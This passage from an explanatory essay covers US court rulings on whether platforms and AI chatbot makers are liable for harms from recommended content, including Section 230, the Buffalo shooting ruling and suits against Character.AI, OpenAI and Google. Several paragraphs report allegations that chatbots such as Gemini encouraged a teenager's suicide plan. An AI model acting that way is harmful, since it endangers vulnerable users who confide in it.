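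Other courts have disagreed. Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect Social* (2025) reports that a New York appeals court held in 2025 that recommending other people's posts is both publishing, which Section 230 protects, and an editorial decision, which the First Amendment protects. Both courts treated the feed as a form of expression, but TikTok lost its Section 230 protection as a result, while the companies in the New York case kept theirs.

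The New York case concerned a teenager's racist mass shooting in Buffalo. Survivors and victims' relatives said that social media had helped to radicalise him. On 23 November 2026 the state's highest court upheld the dismissal of their case by four votes to three, but on different grounds for the main platforms. The majority held that the shooting was not a "natural and foreseeable consequence" of how Meta, Google and Reddit had designed their services, as Peltz reported in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026).

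That reasoning may not protect platforms in cases about self-harm or challenges, where the person hurt is the user. Goldman (2026) notes in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that a footnote limits the ruling to the case's unusual facts, in which the platforms had allegedly harmed the gunman rather than directly harming the plaintiffs. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who cast the deciding vote, wrote that she had "little doubt" a plaintiff could adequately allege a link between a platform's design and harm to young users' mental health.

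### The appeal over choking videos

*Bogard v. TikTok Inc*, a separate case in the Northern District of California, concerns what a platform must do after someone reports a video. Joann Bogard and other parents reported choking videos and other harmful material on TikTok and YouTube, and alleged that the platforms' automated tools found violations in fewer than 5% of them. They argued that the reporting tools were defective products. The judge dismissed the claim because the parents were really objecting to decisions about which videos to leave up. She also found that the distress they described came from watching the videos and from those decisions, rather than from a fault in the tools.

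The parents mentioned recommendation algorithms but did not base their product-liability claim on them, so the case is not a direct test of *Anderson*. But the judge found that the First Amendment also protected the conduct that Section 230 protected. Goldman, in *District Court Again Rejects Plaintiffs' Attempts to Manufacture Common Law Notice-and-Takedown Duties*, reads this as rejecting *Anderson* without saying so, because in *Anderson* the platform could not have both protections for the same feed. The parents appealed, and in June 2026 Google and TikTok urged the appeals court to reject their case, according to MediaPost's *Google And TikTok Battle 'Vigilante' Parents Over 'Choking Challenge' Videos* (2026).

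In August 2026, the same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, let about 2,400 lawsuits over social media addiction proceed without ruling on Section 230 (Stanciuc, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*, 2026). It held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of immunity. Meta has asked the US Supreme Court to review a Nevada ruling that let a similar case go ahead (MediaPost, *Meta To SCOTUS*, 2026). Until the Supreme Court rules on the question, the same recommendation may have different legal consequences in different states.

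### The free-speech objection

Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the August decision will hurt services much smaller than Meta. She says these services will have to fight expensive lawsuits they would eventually win under Section 230, which gives them a reason to take down users' speech. To avoid these suits, a company might delete everything about self-harm, including stories of coping, rather than pay to work out which posts help people.

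Supporters of these lawsuits reply that a user's post is different from a company's product. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, agrees that Section 230 should not block claims about harm from TikTok's own algorithmic design, but doubts the court's reasoning. A federal judge in California used a different argument in August 2026, when refusing to block a state law that stops platforms from giving children algorithmic feeds without parental consent. The judge said software that predicts what users will find interesting is not protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. Google, Meta and TikTok are still fighting that law on appeal.

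The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) describes a brief that takes a middle position. The brief argues that Section 230 should cover recommendations unless the platform contributes to the illegality by doing more than amplifying speech, but should not cover design or engineering decisions that cause harm and can be separated from publishing.

The design argument suits cases about addiction better than cases about imitation. Endless scrolling could be a defect whatever the videos show. But a choking video is dangerous because of what it shows, so a claim about recommending it is hard to separate from a claim about its content, and the free-speech objection is strongest against claims about content. A rule limiting how much of a child's feed can be about any single topic might avoid some of this difficulty, because it would apply to football as well as self-harm.

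### When an assistant writes the words

Section 230 protects a service from claims over information provided by someone else, and anyone partly responsible for creating information counts as its provider. A chat assistant composes its own replies, so its maker has a much weaker claim to immunity than a platform that shows a user's video. An assistant that relays someone else's content may be an exception. When Alexa passed on a dangerous stunt from an online article, Amazon could have argued that the article's publisher had provided the information.

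AI companies can still invoke the First Amendment. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI, Judge Anne Conway declined in May 2025 to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She allowed product-liability claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. Courts may find that distinction hard to apply, since a chatbot's design produces its words. A settlement ended the case in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the app had caused the death of Garcia's son.

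Tech Justice Law filed its October 2026 suits against OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. In November, a lawsuit against Google moved to a federal court in California. In that suit, a North Carolina couple allege that Gemini, on a school-issued laptop, encouraged their 13-year-old daughter's plan for suicide, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. These are allegations, and the cases are at an early stage.

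OpenAI's defence in a Florida case over a university shooting resembles the argument that succeeded in New York. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow suing it replies that the First Amendment does not protect its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

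An AI company may find it harder than a video platform to argue that it could not have foreseen a suicide. A platform can see that someone watched a video, but a user may tell an AI assistant what he is thinking, and safety software may already have flagged it. This could discourage companies from monitoring conversations for danger, because a plaintiff could show that a company that monitored knew more than one that never looked. That incentive would be weaker if courts also treated the failure to look as negligence.

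### Why a legal cause is not a measured effect

American civil courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct more likely than not caused a particular injury, and whether the injury was a foreseeable result. A population study asks how many more injuries happened than would have happened otherwise. Suppose that seeing recommended content multiplies the risk of self-harm by *k*, and that it only adds cases and does not alter the ones that would have happened anyway. For someone who saw the content and was hurt:

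probability that the content caused the injury = (*k* − 1) ÷ *k*

In the earlier example, with 120 injuries instead of 100, *k* is 1.2 and the probability is about 17%. The probability passes 50% only when *k* is above 2, so none of the 120 families could win on the 17% figure alone, even though the content caused 20 of the injuries. Each family would also need evidence about its own child, such as signs that the child copied a particular stunt soon after watching it.

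An assistant's maker could also be liable for a death the assistant encouraged even if the assistant prevented more suicides than it caused, which would be an amplification below 1. Helping other people would not normally excuse what it told the person who died.

When a court decides whether harm was foreseeable, it also judges how far responsibility should extend. Halligan warned in the Buffalo case that if a correlation between social media use and a type of harmful act were enough, liability "would sweep broadly, to say the least". A court could therefore reject a claim even if researchers had found a real statistical link.

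Four families who sued Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube in Delaware on 30 July 2026 may find it difficult to prove that the platforms harmed each child. Their children, aged 13 to 18, died by suicide. The families allege that the platforms were addictive, that years of use brought depression, severe sleep loss and suicidal thoughts, and that the companies knew they were harming young users, according to ABC News' *Social media companies sued over deaths of four teens* (2026). The alleged harm built up over years in which other things in the teenagers' lives may also have changed, so it is harder to trace than the copying of a single video.

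Neither the filing nor the dismissal of a lawsuit establishes whether a platform caused harm. When the New York judges ruled against the Buffalo families, they assumed that the families' factual allegations were true.
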